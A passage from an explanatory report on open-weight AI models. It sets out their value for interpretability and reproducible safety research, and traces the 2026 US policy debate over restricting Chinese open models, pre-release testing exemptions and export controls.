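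Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, depends on the weights even more, because researchers need to read and change the vectors that pass between layers. Commercial interfaces do not normally allow this. Casper and colleagues cite work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an example of independent research made possible by DeepSeek's release of R1. The UK institute's Model Transparency team also needs access to weights for some of its work.

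Experiments on open weights are easier to repeat, because the model stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues published their code, data and models, both filtered and unfiltered. Other researchers can check the results, see which texts the filter removed, and try new defences on the same models. Most open-weight releases allow only part of this, because their developers keep the training data private. Some large developers also do not promise legal protection to researchers who test safety in good faith.

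The broadest argument for release is that society should not depend on a few companies. Lambert asks how people can trust a single group to govern such a powerful technology. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori. The language has almost no commercial market, and the broadcaster does not have to wait for a large company to take an interest.

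Running their own copies of an open model can also protect users from one company's mistake. OpenAI's faulty update of GPT-4o changed the model for its users all at once, whereas a hospital with its own copy of an open model can keep the version it has tested. The hospital then has to find and fix problems itself, and it still relies on a developer such as Moonshot or Alibaba for newer models.

### The American debate of 2026

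Kimi K3 turned restricting open models into a political dispute in the United States. White House officials said that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively barred Americans without a licence from the laboratories' technology. In July 2026, officials were weighing milder measures, such as limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios.

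Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in opposing broad restrictions on open AI models (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). They had commercial as well as principled reasons. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Meta released its own open model the following month.

On 4 August, the White House showed AI companies a plan for testing advanced models before release. The plan left out American open-weight models, according to Xinhua and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The tests are voluntary and apply to closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, though the government could include open models later if their capabilities increase sharply.

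Nobody can recall an open model, so testing before release matters most for these models, and the exemption is hard to justify on the basis of what happens after release. It makes more sense as a judgement about capability, because as long as open models trail closed ones, testers will usually find a dangerous ability in a closed model first. But testing a closed model cannot show how well an open model's safeguards work.

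In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that it does not leave the field to China. Safer American models would give users an alternative but would not remove the Chinese weights already in circulation.

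Legal writers doubt how much restricting open-weight models could achieve. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could carry out a ban.

The United States did not impose a general ban. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. It describes a narrower response of procurement bans, support for American competitors and technical defences against distillation, some of which Anthropic introduced. Lobbying continued,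 and on 2 December *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was asking lawmakers to keep open-weight models available, partly because they lower the cost of AI.
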